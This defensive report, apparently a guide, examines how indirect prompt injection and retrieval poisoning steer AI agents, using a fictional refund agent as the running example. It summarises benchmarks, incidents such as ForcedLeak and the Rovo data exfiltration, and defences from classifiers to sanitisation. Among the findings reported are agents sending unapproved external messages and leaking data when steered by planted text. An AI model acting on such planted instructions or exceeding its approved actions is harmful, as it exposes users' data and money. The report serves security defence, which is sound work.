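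Two annotators working from written rules sometimes disagreed about who had authority over a decision. They checked 111 draft cases against the three conditions and agreed least often on the second, about authority, at 84.7%, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% on the others.

Within each case, the researchers kept the task and the harmful outcome fixed and varied which of six agent beliefs the planted text tried to change. The table shows how each belief would apply to the refund case and gives attack success rates averaged over five models. The last column is for DRIFT's isolator, a defence that uses a language model to detect and remove injected content.

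| Belief under attack | False belief in the refund case | No defence | With DRIFT's isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The agent's job is to pay the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | The policy adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
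| Meaning of an observation | The displayed price leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | The authorised total is the larger sum | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Each case has up to three separately written attacks on each belief, which makes 1,343 single-target attacks. Each case also has one compound attack that combines several. The five models were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was tested on every attack, first without a defence and then with each of seven defences.

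### What the defences stopped

Removing suspicious content worked very well against attacks on the objective, which most resemble the commands in older benchmarks. It worked much less well against false statements about the current state, probably because these read like ordinary facts about the case. In the marketplace setting, the success rate of these attacks fell only from 17.4% to 16.7%.

The camera dispute shows the same pattern on a small scale. The seller wanted the agent to refuse a refund. A plain command to do so failed against all five undefended models, but a fake report from the manufacturer's service centre worked on three.

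The evidence that detection misses attacks on decision rules, available actions and state is stronger than the evidence that these attacks are more dangerous to begin with. Without a defence, all three succeeded more often on average than attacks on the objective, but only the difference for decision rules is clearly larger than chance. With the isolator, the gap between state and objective is 9.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.9 to 14.0), and it persisted when the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a detector.

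Across all the attacks, the seven defences compare as follows. Utility here is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool results from the rest of the context | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
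| DRIFT, isolator only | Detects and removes injected content | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by a policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Requires values that control an action to come from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or apparently sound evidence supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |

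Progent's result is too close to the undefended rate to show that it helped. A tool policy can stop an agent from calling a tool the task doesn't need, but a tampered refund uses the correct tool with a different number. In the runs the researchers examined in detail, on two models, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 tampered calls.

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it completed only 5.8% of ordinary tasks in the marketplace setting. The researchers wrote its policies themselves for this benchmark, so another team might get it to complete more, but a refund desk couldn't operate with a completion rate close to that. The attack rate may also be low partly because the agents rarely got as far as taking an action.

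ARGUS is a more plausible compromise overall, though not for the marketplace. There it completed 90.3% of ordinary tasks but still let through 10.7% of attacks, compared with 12.7% without a defence. ARGUS has to judge which evidence is sound, and a well-written false statement can presumably pass as sound.

### Limits of the benchmark

The figures are useful for comparing defences, but they aren't estimates of risk in a real product. Zhang and colleagues designed each attack to fit the agent's task, whereas a real attacker would often plant text that never reached a relevant decision. They also planted each attack only once, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text after seeing how the defended system behaves. The settings and people are fictional, and the models are now well behind the best available.

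The researchers adapted the defences from published systems themselves, and ran each attack only once on each model. They drafted the cases with Anthropic's Claude, which could have favoured or handicapped the two Claude models. There is no obvious sign of this, since one had the lowest attack rate without defences and the other had the second highest.

The benchmark's most important limit is that every request identifies what settles the decision. A real support worker is more likely to write "please sort this out", which gives the agent less guidance, so these attacks may succeed more often when requests are vague.

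### When authority is unstated or disputed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who gave the example of a travel refund approval that the agent can't verify, also explain formally why this problem is hard. If an agent receives exactly the same evidence whether an approval is real or made up by an attacker, it must carry out the request with the same probability *p* in both cases. It will then carry out a share *p* of the fraudulent requests and refuse a share 1 − *p* of the genuine ones, so reducing one kind of error increases the other by the same amount. The solution is to give the agent a source that distinguishes the two cases, such as the department's own record of approvals, and to add that source as a row in the inventory.

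Stating the boundary in the agent's instructions also helps. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 emails in which a colleague asked for both an internal task that the agent could do and a message to an outsider that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that external messages needed sign-off cut the rate to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. However, they warn that boundaries drawn too tightly make an agent less useful, and that reasonable people disagree about some of them.

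An operator could also put a ranking of sources into the agent's instructions. When Zhang and colleagues did this for each of their settings, the average attack success rate fell from 17.0% to 8.9%, and utility was 99.3%. They caution that the ranking states the same principles they used to build the test cases, so it would probably help less elsewhere.

Telling the model who wrote something is not enough. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied agents that choose between software packages when one publisher includes a false claim about a rival's package in its own description. Even when each description was labelled as its publisher's words, the attack worked in all 72 tests, and the agent repeated the label while relying on the claim. Stronger labelling cut the attack's success rate to 4.2%, but disturbed honest choices more than deleting the claim did.

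Louck and colleagues propose a check on what they call standing. Publishers may make claims about their own packages, and about other subjects only if the platform has given them that right. The check doesn't require judging whether a claim is true, but a language model still has to identify what each sentence is about, and it can get this wrong. The check flagged 0.9% of honest pairs of entries. When the researchers used it to decide which entries to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded, without changing any of 348 honest choices. It can't stop publishers from lying about their own products. It would also need different rules for refund disputes, where buyers must be able to make claims about what the seller sent.

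An application can also work out from each request what each source may decide. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, in which a model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools decides which tool may supply each important value. A flight code, for instance, must come from the flight search and not from a hotel listing. Planted text can't influence this decision, because the model makes it before seeing any data. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 40% to 1%, while utility fell from 79% to 76%.

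AuthGraph can't help when the authorised source itself contains the attacker's value. Its rules also identify sources by tool, not by field. The refund agent gets the price and the buyer's delivery note from the same tool, so an amount typed into the note would appear to come from the authorised source.

Automatic labelling isn't yet reliable enough to replace a person who knows the system. On 20 real tools, PACT identified the role of a value correctly 87.1% of the time and its provenance 77.4% of the time. When Ameur and colleagues had software infer the roles for six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of the values that carry authority. They used a hand-written table of roles in their main tests. Such a table is also the more sensible choice for the marketplace, since its agent has only a few tools.

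If authority remains unclear, the agent can ask the user. In one set of 30 legitimate requests, IntentFlow completed 14 when it blocked every unclear case and 28 when it asked the user about them. Ameur and colleagues assumed that the user always answered correctly, which is optimistic. The coding agents attacked in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* asked for approval, but their explanations repeated the forged information, so a user would probably have agreed.

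None of these proposals settles what an agent should conclude from evidence it is supposed to weigh. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgment integrity and consider it the least developed part of current defences. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the agent's decision on request *q* given data *d*, they require that *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for any added text *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer. For example, flattery in a buyer's message should not affect the refund. Testers can measure this, but the requirement doesn't cover relevant evidence that is false, such as a faked photograph of a broken lamp.

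Restricting the agent's permissions leaves the same gap. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, under its design, data can never give an agent permission for a new action but can still influence which permitted actions it takes. If the refund agent may grant or refuse a $900 refund, a buyer's evidence can still sway the decision. The marketplace can limit this by requiring in its policy that a person decide refunds above a stated amount.

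## Admitting sources and keeping the approval current

Once the inventory is done, the marketplace can decide which sources to connect to the refund agent and on what terms. It might refuse a source, accept only some of its fields, or hold new material until somebody has checked it. It also has to revisit these decisions, because sources change after approval.

### Controls at the point of admission

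| Control | What it stops | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of sources | Text from any site or system that nobody has approved | Staff time for each new request, and useful sources left out | Often not at all, because the hostile text comes from an approved address |
| Review of connectors and tool servers | Tools with hidden instructions or too much access | A specialist's time, again at every update | The agent calls a tool or contacts a server that the task didn't need |
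| Limits on who may write | Text from anyone outside a named group | Contributions from everyone else | An unfamiliar account in the source's edit history |
| Quarantine before indexing | Documents that the check recognises as hostile | Delay, so the agent works from older information | A wrong answer that someone traces to a document the check passed |
| Separate indexes for internal and outside material | Outsiders' text in the results of an internal search | Two stores to maintain, and some missed documents | An outsider's document among the sources for a policy answer |

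An allowlist is the easiest of these to set up, and it works best when it is narrow. The refund agent has no reason to browse the web, so the marketplace can allow the courier's tracking address and block everything else. But the list only limits which addresses the agent can reach, so it wouldn't stop tampered tracking data.

Connectors need closer review because they supply text of their own. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, sends a name and description for each one, and the model uses these to choose which tool to call. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) describes tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a description. Users don't normally see these descriptions, so a reviewer has to read them, and also check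 what the tool can access and who runs the server.

A data source can be unsafe even if its vendor is reputable. In June 2025, Willison relayed a demonstration by the security company Cato of an attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and support tickets. An outsider submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool followed the instructions with the employee's internal privileges and could copy data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. Reviewing the connector's code probably wouldn't have prevented this, but noting in the source inventory that outsiders can write tickets might have. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar risk in a Microsoft service for software teams, where hidden text can steer a coding agent that has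 a developer's permissions.

The marketplace can't stop buyers from writing messages, but it can limit where else they write. Only the buyer and seller on an order need to write to that case. The courier can send its updates as codes from a fixed list, so they contain no free text.

Automatic quarantine works much better against known attacks than against adaptive ones. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a check on new documents, combined with two later defences, in a system that answers using passages retrieved from a store of 2.68 million (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Together, the three defences cut the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%. The researchers then adapted the attack to get past the check, without changing the false claims in the planted documents. All 500 documents they tried passed, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time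 against all three defences, compared with 56% with no defence.

A delay can help even if the check finds nothing, because it gives people time to notice a problem. For example, the marketplace could keep the agent's notes on a case out of the index until the appeal period has ended. A decision overturned on the seller's appeal would then never influence later cases.

Separate indexes are only useful if ordinary software chooses between them. When the refund agent needs to know which remedy applies, the application should search only the policy pages, however well a buyer's message matches the query. Existing access controls don't enforce this, because they restrict who may read a document regardless of who wrote it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes AC-RAG, a system that checks authorisation for retrieved documents, as protecting confidentiality.

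### What authentication proves

Approving a source achieves little if anyone can pretend to be that source. For email, three checks work together:

- **SPF:** a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against the list.
- **DKIM:** the sending domain adds a digital signature to the message, and the receiving server verifies it with a key that the domain publishes.
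- **DMARC:** the domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the one in the sender's address that the recipient sees. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with mail that fails.

A message that passes all three came through a server that the visible domain authorises. The checks prevent outsiders from sending mail from the courier's exact domain, as long as the courier has set them up and the marketplace enforces them. Passing doesn't identify the person who sent the message, because anyone can open an account with a free email provider, or register a domain and configure all three checks for it. Mail from a stolen account will also pass. Strict enforcement also loses some genuine mail, because forwarding and mailing lists can make it fail the checks.

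A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If the marketplace stores a hash of each listing at the time of sale, it can later show that nobody has altered the saved copy. The marketplace has to keep the hash where an attacker can't reach it, because someone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match. A digital signature also identifies the file's origin, because it shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this content.

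None of these checks covers the meaning of the text. A seller can validly sign a listing that contains planted instructions or false claims about the lamp. Authentication is still worth having because it stops strangers from using a trusted name and lets the marketplace trace a hostile listing to an account and close that account.

### Why approvals go stale

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform Agentforce, shows how an approval can stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and many of its customers have a website form where anyone can submit contact details. The security company Noma found that hostile text entered in such a form could steer the agent when it later processed the submission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4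 out of 10.

The attack sent customer details out by putting them in the address of an image. Salesforce had a list of domains that such requests could go to, but the registration of one of them had lapsed. Noma explains, in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that the domain was available to buy, which made it a trusted route out for stolen data.

According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the vulnerability was reported to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, the main fix followed on 8 September, and the details were published on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and now lets its agents send output only to addresses on a trusted list.

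This outbound list limited where data could go, as the list of domains in EchoLeak did, but not what the agent could read. A list of approved sources can also go out of date in this way, possibly with worse results, because whoever buys a lapsed domain on it can write whatever they like for the agent to read.

Tools can change even faster than domains. Microsoft's MCP guidance warns that the operator of a hosted server can alter a tool's description after a user has approved it. Some researchers call this a "rug pull".

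Three measures help to keep approvals current, and they work best together.

The application pins each connector by recording its exact version and a hash of every tool description, and it refuses anything that doesn't match. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone has reviewed them. If the vendor hosts the server, the application can pin the description but not the code behind it, so the tool's behavior could still change.

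**Review after a change.** A new tool description, wider permissions, a new owner or a new group of writers should automatically reopen the approval. Software can detect a changed description by comparing hashes. A change of owner is harder to notice, because a company can sell a domain or a software package without telling the people who rely on it. Giving the agent a new tool should also reopen the approval, because a hostile source can then do more harm.

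Each approval ends on a set date unless a named person renews it, which catches changes that nobody noticed. If nobody renews it, the source disconnects and someone complains, but that is better than leaving a forgotten source connected. People may renew everything without looking, so short approval periods make most sense for sources that outsiders control.

### A source control that left a tool on

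Administrators can manage sources only if the settings work as they appear to. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, which tracks tasks and tickets, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. Atlassian advertises more than 50 connectors and a range of administrator controls. One setting turns off web search for a whole organisation.

*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2026, describes an attack that worked with this setting off. A user uploaded a file that contained hidden text and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a URL on the attacker's site, and opened that URL, which left the data in the site's logs. The user saw some suggested ticket updates and no sign of the attack.

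According to PromptArmor, the setting turned off searching but didn't remove the tool that opens search results. Nothing checked whether the agent had built the address itself. An administrator could reasonably have read "web search: off" to mean that Rovo no longer contacted outside websites. It would be safer to list every tool that can make an outside request and try each one with the setting off.

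PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number, but PromptArmor says it then heard nothing for over two months, despite several follow-ups, and that Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings. The Hacker News (2026) found no confirmed fix as of 8 August. On 8 July, Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw that let a single click on a malicious link make Rovo send out data, but it is unclear from either disclosure whether that fix also affected the attack through files.

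The finding is somewhat less alarming than it sounds. The victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request, although PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". PromptArmor's account is the only evidence that the web search setting can be bypassed, and neither disclosure reports an attack on a real organisation. Administrators can restrict which apps and groups use Rovo, but according to The Hacker News, Rovo's chat stays available on a site with several Jira apps as long as any of them has Rovo enabled.

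### How few planted passages can sway a document store

Large document stores need separate treatment, because nobody can review every passage and the agent reads only the few that match its query. An attacker who can add to the store can change an answer with a false statement alone, if the search retrieves it and the model treats it as true.

In the best-known early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), five planted texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million led the system to give the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset. The tiny fraction is a bit misleading because, as Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters*, the model received only five passages per question, so the planted ones could fill its whole context. The share of retrieved passages that an attacker controls matters more than the share of the store.

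Later attacks need only one document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91%, but on very small collections. The highest rates came from a collection of fewer than 130 legitimate passages and the lowest from one of 9,139. The questions also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap, but *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which expanding the collection also made the attacks less effective.

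Korn's test is more realistic in this respect, with one document planted among 2.68 million passages, and it used 921 questions. An ordinary system using GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it otherwise got right. A design in which the model writes code to examine a much larger set of documents on the topic cut that rate to 24.4%, with about the same accuracy when there was no attack. The attacker didn't know which design was in use, so an attack tailored to the design might succeed more often.

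Newer models are still vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. Those are the rates that 7, 9 and 14 successes in 15 attempts would give, so the test was probably small, and the gap between the first two models may be due to chance.

*RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on corrupted data stores and found that false facts and contradictions did far more harm than mistyped numbers or irrelevant passages. Moderate contradictions could be worse than blatant ones. In the marketplace, a note giving buyers 45 days to report damage, when the real limit is 30, might do more harm than one giving them ten years.

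### Answering from each passage alone

If the model reads all the retrieved passages together, one hostile passage can affect how it treats the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, avoids this by keeping them apart. One version works as follows:

1. Software retrieves ten passages and asks the model the question ten times, with a different passage each time.
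2. It discards answers of "I don't know" and extracts the keywords from the rest, counting each word at most once per answer.
3. It keeps the words that appear in at least a fifth of these answers, or in three of them if that is fewer.
4. The model writes a final answer from those keywords, without seeing any of the passages.

If all ten passages produce an answer, a word has to appear in at least two of the answers to get through. A single planted passage can add only one to a word's count, so the attacker's word gets through only if an answer from another passage also contains it. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one, and the planted passage is enough by itself.

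Because the attacker's influence is limited, software can work out every set of keywords that one planted passage could produce. If the final answer is correct for all of them, no wording of that passage can make it wrong. On one set of current-affairs questions, using a small model, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack and provably right 38% of the time when one of ten passages was hostile. An undefended system scored 69% without an attack and had no guarantee under attack. The 38% is a minimum, and RobustRAG did much better against the attacks the researchers tried, reducing their success rates from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less.

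The method needs eleven model calls where an ordinary system needs one. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) criticizes the method for this and for assuming that benign passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues accept the assumption and argue that without it even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

Reducing answers to keywords also loses a lot of information, which matters most for long answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to select passages. A second model tests each pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie. The main model then reads that group in full. With GPT-4o-mini, ten passages and an injection in one of them,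 the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Condition | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-affairs questions | No attack | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| | Injection in top-ranked passage | 49 | 68 | 70 |
| | Injection in lowest-ranked passage | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Writing biographies | No attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| | Injection in top-ranked passage | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| | Injection in lowest-ranked passage | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

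ReliabilityRAG is clearly the better of the two for biographies. But its guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and the second model rarely misses a contradiction. That model scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

The check compares answers, not actions, which creates a further problem for agents. A passage could answer the question correctly and also contain a command to send an email. Its answer would not contradict the others, so the main model would presumably receive the whole passage, including the command. RobustRAG is safer here because its final step uses only keywords.

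Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid most of the extra model calls. Their software represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, forms every possible group of *n* passages, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. For *K* passages of which *ε* are malicious, the honest groups form a majority when

C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ · C(*K*, *n*),

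where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten passages in pairs, there are 45 pairs. Two malicious passages leave 28 honest pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. So the defence can lose its guarantee while most of the passages are still honest. On one dataset with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, it held the attack success rate to 1% with 71% accuracy. Tan and colleagues designed it for false facts, not for injected instructions.

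Having several models vote does not replace separating the passages. Mohanty and colleagues used three models from different companies, but all three read the same passages. In one test, the models' agreement score reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time.

A defence can also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevented some of the attacker's answers but caused others to appear. An overall attack success rate does not show this, because the two effects partly cancel out.

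For the refund agent, these methods could help with notes on past cases, if enough independent notes cover the same point. They can't help with the buyer's complaint, because only one person wrote it and there is nothing to compare it with. The agent also shouldn't settle a dispute by counting passages, because a buyer who sent six messages would then outvote a seller who sent one.

### Official advice on provenance

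In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to get data from reliable sources, track its provenance, use hashes to detect changes and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions. It covers data for both training and operating AI systems, but some of its most specific advice fits training better. For example, it warns that attackers can buy expired domains that a published dataset still points to, and recommends that the dataset's maintainers supply hashes so that users can detect altered content. This works for a fixed collection but not for a new email, because there is no earlier hash to compare it with.

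Advice specific to prompt injection relies less on knowing where data came from. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine filtering with isolation, minimal permissions and human approval for risky actions. The drawbacks it lists include slower responses, more complexity and blocked legitimate actions. The Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber security centre co-wrote the 2025 guidance, now takes a similar position. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness, meaning the software around the model.

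The two kinds of advice suit different sources. Hashes and signed revisions work well for the marketplace's policy pages, which few people edit and which should rarely change. They help much less with buyers' messages, because the marketplace has to assume that some will be hostile. If it discovers a hostile message, though, staff can use a provenance record to find every note the agent derived from it and delete those notes before they influence another case.

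## Checking and cleaning content before the agent reads it

An approved source can still contain unsafe items, so the marketplace's software also has to check buyers' messages and sellers' listings as they arrive. It can remove material that a human reader wouldn't see, reduce an item to a number or a choice from a list, or run a classifier that looks for planted instructions. The first two methods follow fixed rules, so their results are predictable. A classifier only estimates whether an item contains planted instructions, but it can check the free text that the refund agent needs.

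### Deterministic cleaning

Deterministic cleaning treats every item the same way, whether or not it looks suspicious. For the refund agent, the software might:

- remove text that doesn't show on the page
- remove invisible characters
- turn links into plain text and drop images that load from other sites
- discard comments, document properties and other metadata that the task doesn't need

Hidden text is the hardest of these to deal with. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes so many ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages that a list of known tricks would soon be incomplete. It is safer to compare what a person would see on the page with what the software extracts, and drop anything that appears only in the extracted text.

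This comparison has to happen before the application converts the document to plain text, because the conversion destroys the evidence. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested this on generated one-page PDFs, some with hidden instructions. Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, caught 25% of the injected files when it received the extracted text alone. A detector that also used the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973, and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. Real documents are probably harder to classify, since one program made all the attacks in the test. On one hiding method that the detector hadn't trained on, it did worse than chance at telling an injected file from its harmless counterpart.

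Invisible characters are a problem because models can read them even though people can't. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that models' tokenizers keep some of these characters as distinct tokens. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet. Software can safely delete most of them, but Persian spelling and some emoji depend on a few, so the marketplace would need a short list of exceptions.

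Cleaning can also remove useful content. For example, a scanned invoice often has an invisible layer of text that scanning software added to make the invoice searchable. A rule that deletes all invisible text would leave the agent with nothing to read, unless the application extracts the text again from the image.

The main limit of cleaning is that an injection can be in plain view. Microsoft notes in an account of its own defences that even a plain text file can contain one.

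### Strict formats

A strict format allows only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance, so it has no room for a planted instruction.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a shopping agent that needs to know what customers think of a product. A separate model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. The two scores have only 121 possible combinations, none of which is a command. The researchers also limit the length of any list, since a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. The attack success rate fell to zero for this agent and for two others, a calendar assistant and a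 bug-fixing agent.

That guarantee doesn't cover false values, which Jacob and colleagues leave out of scope. A hostile review could still get the reading model to return a score of 0 for an excellent product. Using the median score limits the effect of one such review, but doesn't help if a competitor writes most of the reviews.

For the refund agent, strict formats suit some fields much better than others.

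| Field | Possible strict format | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Email: sender | Account number, matched by software | Nothing it needs |
| Email: body | Type of problem and remedy wanted, each from a list; date of the problem | Partial damage, unusual circumstances, offers to compromise |
| Buyer's photographs | Visible damage: yes, no or unclear | Where the damage is and how bad it is |
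| Listing text | Condition, from a list | Specific promises and defects, such as a chip on the base |
| Order record: price paid | Already a number | Nothing |
| Order record: delivery note | Leave it out | Rarely anything |
| Tracking status | Code from a fixed list, with a time | The driver's remarks |
| Policy page | None that works well | Exceptions and conditions |
| Notes on past cases | Reason code, outcome and amount | The reasoning that makes a case comparable |

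The policy page can stay as text, because only five known editors can change it. The buyer's message is harder to handle. Suppose a buyer writes that the lamp works but the shade is cracked, and that they would happily keep it for $15 off. The strict format reduces this to "damaged" and "other", so the agent never receives the offer, a compromise that would have suited everyone.

A person could handle every case that includes an "other". The marketplace can estimate the workload before launch by running the format on old cases and counting how many would need a person. Letting buyers choose from the list on a form is also better, because then no model has to interpret their message.

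### How an injection classifier works

For text that has to stay as text, most applications rely on a classifier, usually a small language model trained to recognise injections. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains the model on examples labelled "harmless" or "injected".
2. When a tool returns a result, the application sends the text to the classifier before adding it to the agent's context.
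3. The classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1.
4. The application flags the item if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Most classifiers receive only the text, without the user's request or the order record, so they can't check whether a claim in it is true. Many also process only the first part of a long document, so an application can split the document into overlapping pieces, score each piece, and use the highest score.

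Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial classifier, can scan what the user types and what a tool returns. According to Microsoft, its categories of document attack include commands to gather information, defraud the user or change the system's rules. For each request, it reports whether it detected an attack and filtered the content. The developer can set it to block detected attacks or only annotate them.

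Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models. An older version of Microsoft's documentation, *Prompt Shields*, lists eight languages that the company specifically trained and tested the tool on, and warns that quality may vary in others. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* promises fewer false positives but gives no figures, so customers need to measure the rates on their own data.

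### Current detection and false-alarm rates

There are better figures for open detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on what agents' tools return. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the data and repeated the calls. The comparison also included BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

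The table gives detection rates at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and false-alarm rates at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
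| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

A team that tested only on BIPIA would probably choose PIGuard, which was trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs and missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard also gave the maximum score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on similar kinds of input, though Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data that could be checked.

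The τ-bench results are the most relevant to the refund agent, because Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace's sellers would write. But the results are probably too favourable. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless items as in the test, and the attacks were fixed, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of items an agent reads. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and its errors are independent, a refund agent that reads ten harmless items would have at least one false alarm in 9.6% of cases. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless tool results in the AgentDojo benchmark, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

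Large general models are not necessarily better at detecting injections than small specialised ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of web pages containing injections, most of them found on live websites, and paired each page with a clean copy. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% to 5%, but its scores imply that it missed about a fifth of the attacks. The researchers' small detector caught about 98% of attacks in HTML, with 1.35% false alarms, and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. The small detector had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on other pages from the same benchmark. Its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

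### The base-rate problem

A detector with an impressive score can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because hostile items are so rare. Suppose the marketplace scans 1,000,000 items, of which 10 are hostile, with a detector that catches 90% of hostile items and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged item is really hostile is

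9 ÷ (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%, or about 1 in 557.

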